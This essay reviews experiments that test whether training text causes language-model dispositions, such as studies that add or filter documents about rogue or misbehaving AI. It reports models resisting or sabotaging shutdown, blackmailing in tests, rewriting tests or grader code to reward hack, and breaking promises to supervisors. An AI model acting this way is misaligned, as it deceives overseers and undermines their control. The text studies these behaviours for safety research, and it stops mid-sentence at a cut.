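# Sufficiency and Necessity in Causal Tests of Where Language Model Dispositions Come From

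## What it means to ask where a model's disposition came from

A large language model is a program that produces text. It gets its abilities and habits from training on a very large body of text, called a corpus. Some habits appear across situations that have little in common. For example, a model may flatter its users, refuse requests readily, or deceive when a task gives it a reason to. Researchers want to know which parts of the corpus such habits come from, partly out of scientific interest and partly because a developer who knew could change the text and get a better-behaved model. To find out, they add documents to the training data, remove documents from it, or start from a finished model and work backward to the documents that influenced it.

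Suppose a model tends to resist shutdown. When an operator in a test is about to switch it off, the model argues against the decision or disables the script that would carry it out. Researchers do see behavior of this kind in tests, although Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported a Google DeepMind finding that self-preserving sabotage almost vanished once prompts stopped stressing the model's goals. A plausible explanation is that the model learned the behavior from thousands of stories about rogue AI in its training data. This could mean that such stories can make a model resist shutdown, that this model would resist less if the stories had been missing, or that the stories caused the resistance in this model. An experiment can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

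### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each continuing from the one before. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, an untrained model practices predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller amount of more carefully chosen text. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. For a chat model, this stage produces the assistant. The model practices on example conversations, and developers reward or prefer some answers over others.

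The stages of training use very different amounts of data. Olmo 3 7B, whose makers publish their data, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining and 45 billion in post-training, so post-training accounts for less than 1% of the total (*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026).

Stories about rogue AIs could appear in any of these stages. Most will be in pretraining because most text is, but that doesn't mean pretraining settles the disposition. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, both stages could contribute to shutdown resistance. The stories would supply a character who wants to survive, and post-training would settle how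 much the Assistant resembles that character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the idea some support. In two families of open models, internal patterns that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy appeared early in pretraining, and patterns taken from the pretrained model could still steer the post-trained one. The study leaves for later work the question of which pretraining text formed these patterns.

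### What a disposition is

A disposition here is a broad tendency in how a model behaves across many situations. Philosophers' usual example is a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that a thing has a disposition to do something under a certain condition exactly when it would do it if that condition held. On this analysis, a model has a disposition to resist shutdown if it would resist when someone tried to shut it down, even if nobody ever tries.

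To measure a disposition, testers set up the condition and count what happens. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, and reported the misalignment rate, which is the share of scenarios in which the model picked the misaligned action. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so a rate of 45% is close to chance. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) uses longer interactions to measure self-preservation. A second model plays out 36 scenarios of shutdown, replacement or lockout with the model under test, for up to eight turns each, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the model was a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, and it scored 8 for arguing openly for its own continuation without refusing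 or deceiving anyone.

A disposition differs from a capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills that may still do badly at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. A disposition also differs from whatever behavior the current prompt brings out. *EigenBench* (2025) compared five models, each under five different persona instructions, on a measure of their values. The instructions accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. Training data is the natural place to look for the source of that 21%.

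A disposition can be masked, as in the philosophers' example of a fragile glass. If the glass is wrapped in packing material, it won't break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Similarly, a model that answers every question about shutdown with a stock disclaimer may have a tendency that the disclaimer masks, and we can't tell from a low test score whether the tendency is masked or missing.

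### Why a disposition is harder to trace than a fact

A researcher who wants to know where a model learned that Paris is the capital of France can start with the documents that mention both Paris and France. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test in *Rewriting History*. They chose questions that the model answered correctly at some point in pretraining. They then found the matching documents in the stretch of data just before that point, edited them so that the two names no longer occurred together, and retrained from the last saved copy of the model over the edited stretch. If the model then got the question wrong, those documents mattered. The tracing was incomplete even for facts, and they concluded that existing ways of finding the relevant documents only partly explain why a model can answer.

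Nobody can list search terms that would find all the training text that might lead a model to resist shutdown. That text could include novels about robots, essays on self-preservation, transcripts of employees arguing against their dismissal, and any dialogue in which someone insists on finishing a job.

The training data that causes a disposition may look unrelated to it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for small post-training datasets, each with about 150 prompts and responses, that read like ordinary data but increase one of eight behaviors a reader wouldn't expect, such as resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575 datasets. One contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it answered criticism with repeated apologies. Machine-learning researchers then read datasets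 from a sample of 64 and guessed their effects. In 63% of trials, they named a behavior that the dataset did induce, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

About two thirds of the 64 datasets raised shutdown resistance, although the search had aimed only eight of them at it. Ye and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the model more willing to engage with the shutdown questions, which it had often met with disclaimers or template refusals. If so, those refusals had been keeping the score down, and it rose without any text about machines that want to survive. The search selected these datasets for their effects, the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the team trained on the same data again, so the result doesn't show that ordinary post-training data usually raises shutdown resistance. It does weaken the argument for the rogue-AI explanation that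 a model could only have learned shutdown resistance from such text.

### Adding, removing and working backward

An insertion test trains a model with chosen documents added and compares it with a model trained without them. The added documents are often synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote them to resemble ordinary training text. In the shutdown example, a team might generate a million stories about AI systems that sabotage their off switches, mix them into the corpus, and see whether the new model resists shutdown more. In a removal test, the team instead finds the rogue-AI stories already in the corpus, takes them out, trains again, and checks whether the new model resists less.

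Data attribution starts from a trained model and scores the training documents by their estimated effect on, or link to, one of the model's behaviors. Many methods try to estimate how removing a document would have changed that behavior, without retraining the model.

People usually care about the comparison with a natural training run, meaning a run on the corpus as collected, with nothing added or removed for an experiment. The model that resisted shutdown came from such a run. Insertion and removal tests produce other models and compare those.

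### Training as a procedure with a score at the end

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes machine learning as three steps: choose the training data, run a learning algorithm on it, and measure the resulting model. Together, these steps form a single function from data to a number. Let D be the corpus and r the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the documents. Then T(D, r) is the resulting model's trait score, for instance its misalignment rate. T includes everything else about the training method, from the size of the model to the post-training recipe.

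The seed is there because the same corpus can yield different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as one draw from a distribution over possible models, which means that a difference between two single runs mixes the effect of the data with luck. The usual remedy is to average. Write T(D) for the average of T(D, r) over seeds, and let S be the body of text in question, such as the rogue-AI stories. Then:

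Insertion effect of S = T(D + S) − T(D)

Removal effect of S = T(D) − T(D without S)

The insertion effect and the removal effect of a body of text S are both positive when S raises the trait. The effect of removing S from a corpus D equals the effect of inserting S into D without S, because both compare the same two corpora. When an insertion test and a removal test give different results, either the rest of the corpus differed between the tests or the experimenters inserted one body of text and removed another.

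The second of these is common, and Tice and colleagues provide an example. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. On scenarios drawn from articles about AI safety, the model trained on the unaltered corpus had a misalignment rate of 45%. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that choose badly, at about 1% of the training tokens, raised the rate to 51%, an insertion effect of 6 points. Filtering most discussion of AI out of the original corpus instead lowered it to 31%, a removal effect of 14 points. These effects are not directly comparable because the two interventions involved different text. The added documents were synthetic and all about misbehavior. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI as well as evil machines from science fiction, and the team filled the gap by repeating other documents.

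Each average in this case also comes from a single training run. Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat runs with new seeds because each one took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Their error bars come from eight ways of formatting the questions, so they measure sensitivity to format but not random variation between training runs. They cite other work that found training fairly stable from seed to seed, which gives some reassurance about a gap of 14 points but less about a gap of 6.

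An average can hide how much training runs differ. In a toy example by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between runs. Imagine two corpora that both give an average shutdown-resistance rate of 20%. With the first, every run produces a model that resists 20% of the time. With the second, four runs in five produce a model that never resists, and the fifth produces one that always does. T(D) is the same for both corpora, but the difference would matter a great deal to a developer who can do only one training run.

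"D" also poses a practical problem, because the corpus may already contain some of what the experimenters want to add. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorization, dealt with this by first deleting 7,540 documents that matched the planned insertions, so that the number of copies in the final corpus was accurate. This works when the inserted text is specific enough to match. But a corpus collected from the web already contains many passages about rogue AI, and no matching rule will find every passage that expresses the same idea as the inserted text.

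### Sufficient and necessary, relative to what

A body of text S is sufficient for a trait if adding it produces the trait, given the rest of the corpus, the amount added and the training method. It is necessary if the trait would be absent or weaker without it, given the same background. For an all-or-nothing trait, both definitions translate directly into the formulas. If a model counts as shutdown-resistant when its score T passes some threshold, then S is sufficient if T(D) is below the threshold and T(D + S) is above it, and necessary if T(D) is above the threshold and T(D without S) is below it.

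Most real traits come in degrees, so "necessary" and "sufficient" need to refer to amounts. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the filtered model still picked the misaligned action 31% of the time. The removed text was therefore necessary for part of the score, and calling it necessary for misalignment without saying how much would be misleading. Similarly, inserted text that raised the rate from 45% to 51% was sufficient for 6 more percentage points on that test. On a second set of questions, for which the team had written no matching documents, the added text made no difference, and both models scored 40%.

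People tend to underestimate how much background conditions matter in tests of necessity and sufficiency. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, as Pearl notes in *Probabilities of causation*, but people wouldn't accept it as the explanation. Similarly, removing all the English from a model's training data would certainly stop it from arguing against its shutdown in English, but that wouldn't show that the resistance came from English prose. Tests of sufficiency have a similar weakness, because added stories can produce this resistance only in a model that has already learned from other text what a computer is and what switching one off means.

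A claim that some kind of text caused a disposition also needs to specify the amount of that text. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the share of each kind of text in a corpus as a treatment that can vary continuously, like the dose of a drug. A trait that appears when rogue-AI stories make up 1% of the tokens may not appear when they make up 0.01%, and an insertion test at 1% doesn't show whether it would.

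The training method can change the answer too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose pretraining included synthetic text meant to instill a particular assistant persona. The misalignment rate dropped only when the post-training data matched that persona. Tice and colleagues gave all their models identical post-training, and the one that had seen extra documents about misaligned AI came out less misaligned than the one trained on the unaltered corpus. Those documents, added to the same corpus, had raised the misalignment score before post-training but were associated with a lower score after it. A claim that some text "causes misalignment" is therefore incomplete without the training stage at which misalignment was measured.

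### Can it, does it depend on it, did it

Blaming stories about rogue AI for the model that resists shutdown raises three questions. The first is whether such text can produce the trait, which an insertion test addresses. The second is whether the trait depends on the text, which a removal test addresses for a given corpus and method. The third is whether the text was the source, meaning the text that in fact produced the trait in a particular run. "The model learned it from those stories" sounds like an answer to the third question. The dispute over why Anthropic's Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests is largely about a claim of this kind.

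Outside machine learning, there is an old distinction between general causal claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, and claims about a single case, such as that one patient's smoking caused that patient's cancer. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) points out that research on causality has mostly dealt with the general kind, while explanations require the particular kind. Ilyas and Engstrom draw a related distinction within data attribution. Most methods predict how a newly trained model would behave, on average, if the data were different, but people often want to know how a given document affected the model they already have. They propose fixing r, the seed and every other random choice, and comparing T(D, r) with T(D without S, r).

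This applies the test to a single run and removes chance from the comparison, but it still measures how much the trait depends on S. Under redundancy, where several bodies of text could each produce the trait, the difference may be close to zero even if S produced it in that run.

Experimenters can sometimes narrow down the source if they control enough of the data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a model whose pretraining text cited a constitution written for it, a list of principles divided into articles. The experimenters removed from the post-training data every example that cited certain articles. The finished model still cited those articles when a prompt called for them, so the citations must have come from pretraining. The inference holds because citations are easy to search for and the experimenters knew where every one occurred. A reluctance to be switched off is not easy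 to search for, and no one knows every place it appears in the trillions of tokens of web text used to train a model.

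## Experiments that add documents

Experimenters who add newly written passages about resisting shutdown to a corpus, instead of searching for existing ones, know exactly which passages they added. Language models can write such passages cheaply. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for roughly a billion tokens of synthetic documents.

### Describing a behavior without showing it

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that violates the intent of whoever set it. For example, a model asked to fix a program might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether a model does this more after training on text that describes it as a reward hacker.

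Researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents about a fictional Claude. In the pro-hacking documents, Claude reward hacks whenever it can. In the anti-hacking documents, it follows the user's intent and never reward hacks. Neither set demonstrates reward hacking, so a model couldn't learn it by copying examples and would have to apply a description of Claude to its own conduct. The pro-hacking set had 149.9 million tokens and the anti-hacking set had 92.3 million, and each model trained on its set three times. The difference in size probably matters little, since most of the change in behavior came within roughly the first 59 million tokens.

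The team trained several base models (models that have not yet had post-training) on each set, then gave them tasks that invite cheating. One task was to write a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, which a model could hack by exaggerating the features or playing down reported problems. For the model labeled XL, the share of responses with reward hacking was 4.7% before training on any of the documents, 9.1% after training on the pro-hacking documents, and 3.5% after training on the anti-hacking documents. For a Haiku model, from one of Anthropic's smaller lines, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 7.2%, and 2.9%.

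Two models were exceptions to this pattern. The pro-hacking documents produced no increase in model L, and the team doesn't know why. The anti-hacking documents produced no decrease in model S, perhaps because S gave unrelated or rambling answers 10–15% of the time regardless of the documents.

Post-training removed most of these effects. After light reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the function that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the same model without the documents. More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero and, in all but one variant, removed the extra deception that the documents had caused. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, although some may be noise. Hu and colleagues tested supervised training on example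 answers separately from reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. They expect a production pipeline, which uses both, to weaken the effects further.

### Adding documents from the start of training

Hu and colleagues used models that had already finished pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In their main runs, they mixed synthetic documents into both stages.

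The researchers based the documents on scenarios from their test. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of these scenarios from blog posts, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and another 1,503 from a textbook. For each scenario in the first group, language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the misaligned action, and about as many in which it takes the aligned one. The documents took the form of research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts, film summaries and other formats, and explained why the AI chose that action. The team generated no documents for the textbook scenarios, so results on those scenarios show whether an effect extends beyond the situations the documents cover.

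The table shows the misalignment rates, in percent, that Tice and colleagues found. "Matched" questions are based on the articles, and "held-out" questions come from the textbook. The last column is for models without a system prompt (a standing instruction about what kind of assistant to be).

| Added documents | Matched | Held-out | Matched, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 | 35 |
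| Misaligned, throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Misaligned, in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Aligned, throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Aligned, in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Aligned documents had a large effect that carried over to the held-out questions, while misaligned documents spread through all of training had a small effect that did not carry over. I am wary of reading much into this difference.

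In the run behind this result, the model's misalignment rate fell sharply early in midtraining, even though the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same. The team found no explanation. Each condition was run only once, so we can't tell whether the drop would happen again.

The model trained with misaligned documents throughout ended up below the baseline after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest this happened because early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

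The timing of the added documents mattered more than their quantity. Adding about 500 million tokens of misaligned documents late in training raised the rate far more than spreading 5.5 billion tokens throughout, and the increase also appeared on the held-out questions. The rate was still higher after post-training, at 45% or 46% compared with 35%.

### The same documents in a stronger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported the effect of these documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The team trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the aligned documents, or about 340 million tokens, and a second copy on as many misaligned documents. A third copy received neither set. All three then went through post-training in mathematics, coding and question answering. The team left out safety training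 so that it wouldn't mask or amplify the documents' effect.

As expected, of the three models, the one given aligned documents did best on the questions from Tice and colleagues, and the one given misaligned documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, which left less room for improvement.

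The order did not hold on seven chat tests, which included tests of deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The model with misaligned documents did at least as well as the baseline on every test. It beat the model with aligned documents on a benchmark about concern for human well-being, but did worse than that model on blackmail. In agentic tests, where a model takes actions to complete a task and may secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

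If models simply imitated the AI characters they read about, the misaligned documents should have lowered the chat scores. OpenAI suggests that both sets helped because they made alignment more salient as a topic, whatever the AI in the documents did. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. OpenAI itself raises the possibility that documents full of AI systems under evaluation may help a model recognize a test and behave well for that reason. The baseline model also skipped the extra training step, so some of the improvement might come from additional training on any text.

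### Comparing opposite contents on one topic

An experimenter can separate these explanations with three sets of documents. Let S⁺ be documents that depict the behavior, S⁻ documents on the same topic and in the same style that depict its opposite, and U an equal amount of unrelated text. Then:

Effect of content = T(D + S⁺) − T(D + S⁻)

Effect of topic ≈ ½[T(D + S⁺) + T(D + S⁻)] − T(D + U)

The formula for the topic is only approximate, because it assumes that the two opposite contents push equally hard in opposite directions.

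In the post-trained models of Tice and colleagues, the topic of the added documents can explain much of the result when they were spread throughout training, but little of it when they were added after midtraining. With documents spread throughout training, the models given the misaligned and aligned sets scored 27% and 13%, a difference of 14 points. Their average of 20% was 15 points below the model with no added documents, which has to serve as the baseline here in place of a model given unrelated text. By this rough measure, the topic changed the score about as much as the content did. With documents added after midtraining, the content made a difference of about 30 points and the topic only about 4.

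To make a similar comparison, Hu and colleagues checked that their two sets of documents used words related to reward hacking about equally often. The anti-hacking documents reduced reward hacking in the XL model but raised the share of responses in which it reasoned about maximizing reward from 0.5% to 2.2%. The pro-hacking documents raised that share to 7.3%. Some of the anti-hacking documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, so they too encouraged the model to think about reward.

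In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model does whatever it believes its grader will reward by comparing two copies trained on opposite documents. The grader is the automated process that scores the model during training. One copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other trained on documents with those two preferences swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using that tool.

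Højmark and colleagues applied this method to saved copies from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. A copy from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. For an early copy, the rates were 40% and 24%, both well below its rate before it saw any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty and promise-keeping more salient. A researcher who used only the documents about a grader that rewards finishing at all costs would have seen the early copy become more honest, and might have concluded that such documents teach honesty.

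### What a positive result establishes

If a trait increases by more than chance would explain after experimenters insert documents, the added text raised the trait in that model. The experimenters chose which model got the documents, so they don't have to worry that a hidden difference in the original data explains the result. Applying this result to rogue-AI stories on the web requires further assumptions.

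Amount and repetition are the most obvious of these. Tice and colleagues trained their model on thousands of documents about each of 2,671 dilemmas, and ordinary web text is unlikely to cover any of them so thoroughly. Hu and colleagues warn that generating so many documents and grouping them at the end of pretraining made their facts artificially salient.

A small number of documents can also be highly concentrated. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked helpful AI with compassion for animals and were written to repeat the same key phrases across many subjects. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers 0.19 million,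 so the comparison doesn't show that documents work better than an equal amount of answers.

Style may also matter. Tice and colleagues tried adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced misalignment much less than the documents written around the test scenarios. This may be because most of a novel is plot and setting, or because the stories resembled the test questions less. The experiment covered only stories about good AI, but it should make people more cautious about claiming that novels about bad AI have a strong effect. An effect from synthetic documents that spell out an AI's reasons for deceiving its evaluators doesn't show that *2001: A Space Odyssey* would have the same effect.

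How broad a claim the result supports depends partly on how closely the test resembles the documents. OpenAI found clear differences on questions that resembled the documents but no average difference in agentic tasks. Tice and colleagues found little change in broad personality traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness, even though their documents had large effects on choices in AI safety scenarios. If a disposition is a tendency across many situations, a higher score on questions that closely match the documents is weak evidence of one.

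In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how far learning from documents extends. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign trading runs to crews under a charter with seven clauses. Their documents covered all seven clauses, but the later training examples demonstrated only five. A model with 110 billion parameters followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model trained on unrelated text instead of the charter documents. When the team replaced worked examples of those two clauses with descriptions, the gain shrank. Hu and colleagues showed that descriptions can change behavior, but this result suggests that documents have more effect when they contain something close to the tested behavior.

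A positive result can also come from a disposition that the model already had. Højmark and colleagues used documents that described what graders and other authorities want but deliberately left out how AI models respond. From these documents, the late copy of o3 could learn that breaking a promise would be rewarded. The early copy responded much less to the same documents, so the model's readiness to act on that information had grown during earlier reinforcement learning. Similarly, if stories about shutdown make a model resist shutdown more, they may have taught it to value survival, or they may have given it a new occasion to act on an existing tendency to finish tasks regardless of the consequences.

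### Adding to a corpus that already contains such text

Stories about dangerous AI were in the corpus before anyone wrote synthetic ones. Let N be that natural text and B everything else, so that the ordinary corpus D is B + N. The usual insertion test then measures an increment:

Increment from S = T(B + N + S) − T(B + N)

To find out whether S is sufficient without help from similar text, the experimenter needs a corpus stripped of N:

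Effect of S on its own = T(B + S) − T(B)

The effect of adding synthetic stories can depend a great deal on whether the corpus already contains natural ones. Suppose a model resists shutdown 10% of the time if its corpus contains no rogue-AI stories, 40% with either the natural or the synthetic stories, and 42% with both. An ordinary insertion test, which adds the synthetic stories to a corpus that already contains the natural ones, would find an increase of 2 points, although the synthetic stories alone can raise the rate by 30. The test can also err in the other direction. If neither set of stories is large enough to have any effect alone, but together they raise the rate from 10% to 40%, the test would find an increase of 30 points.

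The rise from 45% to 51% in the experiment by Tice and colleagues measures only the added effect of the misaligned documents, because the corpus already discussed AI at length. When the team added aligned documents to its filtered corpus throughout training, the misalignment rate was 4% on both sets of questions. But they report no rate for misaligned documents added to that filtered corpus, which would show whether such documents can produce the trait without the natural ones. The experiments by Hu and colleagues and by OpenAI also measure an added effect, because their models had finished ordinary pretraining before the documents were added.

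Removing documents from a corpus is expensive and never complete. It is easier to add documents about something that doesn't exist, and Baines and colleagues did this with their charter. In one experiment, they trained models on the documents and then on examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and a model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time. The charter's rules could not have been in the model's earlier training data, but the ideas behind them could have been, since the charter draws on egalitarian principles and both fairness and profit are common topics in ordinary text.

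O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, came closer to an empty background by adding a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave in a special mode, marked by the new token, and behave well outside it. They then trained it to give harmful advice, using a prompt that placed it in the special mode, and tested it without that prompt. The model whose documents had the widest mix of misbehavior showed broad misalignment at a rate of 17%, compared with 41% for a model that had not seen the documents. The same prompts didn't reduce misalignment without the documents, so the model must have learned what the token meant from the added text.

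This is about as close to a test of sufficiency as current experiments get, but the result did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. The method also works only for associations that researchers can invent. Deception and self-preservation already appear throughout most of human literature, so insertion tests of those traits will usually measure the effect of adding more such text.

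### When the added documents change nothing

OpenAI's agentic results are evidence that adding those 340 million tokens to that model at that stage had no large average effect on those tests. As the team points out, the results don't rule out an effect from more documents, different documents or earlier insertion. Model size can matter too. Baines and colleagues saw no effect on behavior in a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried, up to 50 million tokens, but did see effects in larger models.

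A null result is more informative if the experimenters check that the model learned what the documents taught. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether synthetic documents could keep models that learn to reward hack from becoming broadly misaligned. The documents taught the model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned, and the model expressed this belief under direct questioning, in debate and under adversarial prompts. The documents still failed to prevent the broader misalignment, whereas prompts during training that presented hacking as aligned behavior reduced it. Since the model had learned the belief, a failure to absorb the documents can't explain the result.

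Later training can also hide or override what a model has learned. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 of their 8,192 training examples to favor profit over the charter, the share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, the advantage of the animal-compassion documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. A behavioral test run after either round of training would show little or no effect from documents that had a clear effect earlier.

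An effect that seems to have disappeared may return with further training. In an additional experiment, Hu and colleagues gave their models supervised training in helpfulness, after which all of them showed little reasoning about reward. The team then trained the models in a simple environment that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. The model that had read the pro-hacking documents developed much more reward-seeking reasoning than the others. Testing only before this last step would have missed the documents' influence on how the model responded to further training.

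Finally, a null result from an insertion test is weak evidence about the effect of text that was already in the corpus. OpenAI's baseline model had already been exposed, through ordinary pretraining, to whatever the web contains about AI systems that turn on people. If that text had already had its full effect, adding more like it would change nothing. The agentic results are therefore equally compatible with the original stories having a large effect or no effect.

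## Experiments that remove documents

In a removal test, experimenters first have to find the relevant text, and whatever they miss stays in the training data.

### Taking AI out of a pretraining corpus

Tice and colleagues used a blocklist of 685 terms to find text about AI. Some terms alone were enough to remove a document, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000, companies such as OpenAI, and technical vocabulary such as "transformer". Other terms counted only in combination. The filter removed any document that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word such as "kills" or "dangerous", however far apart the two words were.

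The team labeled 529 documents by hand to tune the list. In 230 of them, AI systems or other intelligent non-human beings came into conflict with people. The team wanted the list to flag all 230 but less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The team repeated other documents to keep the corpus at its original size. The list probably misses some similar text elsewhere because the team tuned it to those 230 documents.

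Filtering lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 31% on the article scenarios and from 40% to 22% on the held-out textbook scenarios. It barely changed general ability. After post-training, the two models averaged 48% and 49% on seven standard benchmarks.

The removed text was therefore necessary for some, but not all, of the trait on both sets of questions. The filtered model may have learned the rest from text about people who lie or seek power, or from AI text that the filter missed. Some of its remaining misaligned answers may also be guesses.

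The filter's benefit depended on what else was in the training data. When Tice and colleagues added aligned synthetic documents throughout training, filtering the rest of the corpus lowered the rate on article questions only from 9% to 4%. When they added such documents after midtraining, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, at 3% compared with 1%.

Post-training also narrowed the gap. Without a system prompt, the unfiltered model scored 35% after post-training and the filtered model scored 31%. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", they scored 41% and 31%. Perhaps the prompt triggered behavior that the unfiltered model had learned from documents about AI, most of which were missing from the filtered model's training data.

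### What the filter can and can't show

The experiment suggests that text about AI in general contributed to misalignment, but it doesn't separate the effect of negative portrayals from that of other text about AI. Most flagged documents mentioned an intelligent machine and contained a negative word, but "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers, and the filter removed a report on a public meeting about military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. To isolate the effect of negative portrayals, the team would have needed a second model, trained with an equal amount of neutral text about AI removed instead. A third model, trained with a random 9% of the corpus removed, would have helped control for the filter's effect on how often the model saw the remaining text.

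Personality test results are another reason for caution, because the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. A reader who saw only these scores might conclude that removing text about AI makes models more sinister. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned too little about how an AI system behaves, so its answers were closer to random. Guessing can't explain the fall to 31% on the misalignment scenarios, since random answers would have pushed the rate up toward 50%.

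The unfiltered model, which serves as the baseline, favored answers by their position, first or second, more than any other model in the study. Testers presented every question in both orders, so answers that depend only on position come out misaligned half the time. If a model picks the first option 60% of the time, which is at the edge of the range for most of the prompts, about a fifth of its answers depend on position alone. This would raise a true misalignment rate of 31% to about 35%. A bias of that size could account for 4 of the 14 points, and chance variation between single training runs could account for more.

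Tice and colleagues also used the filtered model in a removal test for a different trait, emergent misalignment. A model shows this trait when fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, makes it misaligned in conversations unrelated to that dataset. They fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. All of the models became broadly misaligned, including the filtered one, and no pretraining corpus consistently prevented this. After fine-tuning on the medical advice, the filtered model argued that society should strictly enforce gender roles. Large amounts of text about dangerous AI are evidently not necessary for emergent misalignment, at least in models of this size.

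### Removing examples from fine-tuning data

Pretraining is too expensive to repeat for every suspect body of text, but fine-tuning is much cheaper. In 2026, Rosser and Lee used fine-tuning to test whether developers can remove an unwanted habit by finding and deleting the examples that cause it.

They started from the midtrained version of Olmo 3 7B and trained it on about 25,000 example responses, a 1% sample of the data that its makers had used for supervised fine-tuning (the step of post-training in which a model imitates example answers). To save computing, they trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones alone. They then chose seven behaviors that were more common after this training than before:

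- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- leaning toward the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, they wrote 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against a rubric.

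Rosser and Lee used several methods to rank the 25,000 examples by their likely contribution to each behavior. In the simplest, a language model rated every example. Another used a probe, a small classifier that detects signs of the behavior in the model's internal activity. The rest compared internal activity before and after training, or used EK-FAC, a method that estimates each example's influence from the mathematics of training. For each method, they removed the top 10% of examples, retrained the model and repeated the test. They later did the same with the top 25%.

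They compared each result with a model that had lost the same number of examples at random. Any removal leaves less training data, which can weaken a behavior by itself. If S is the chosen set and U is a random set of equal size, the quantity of interest is:

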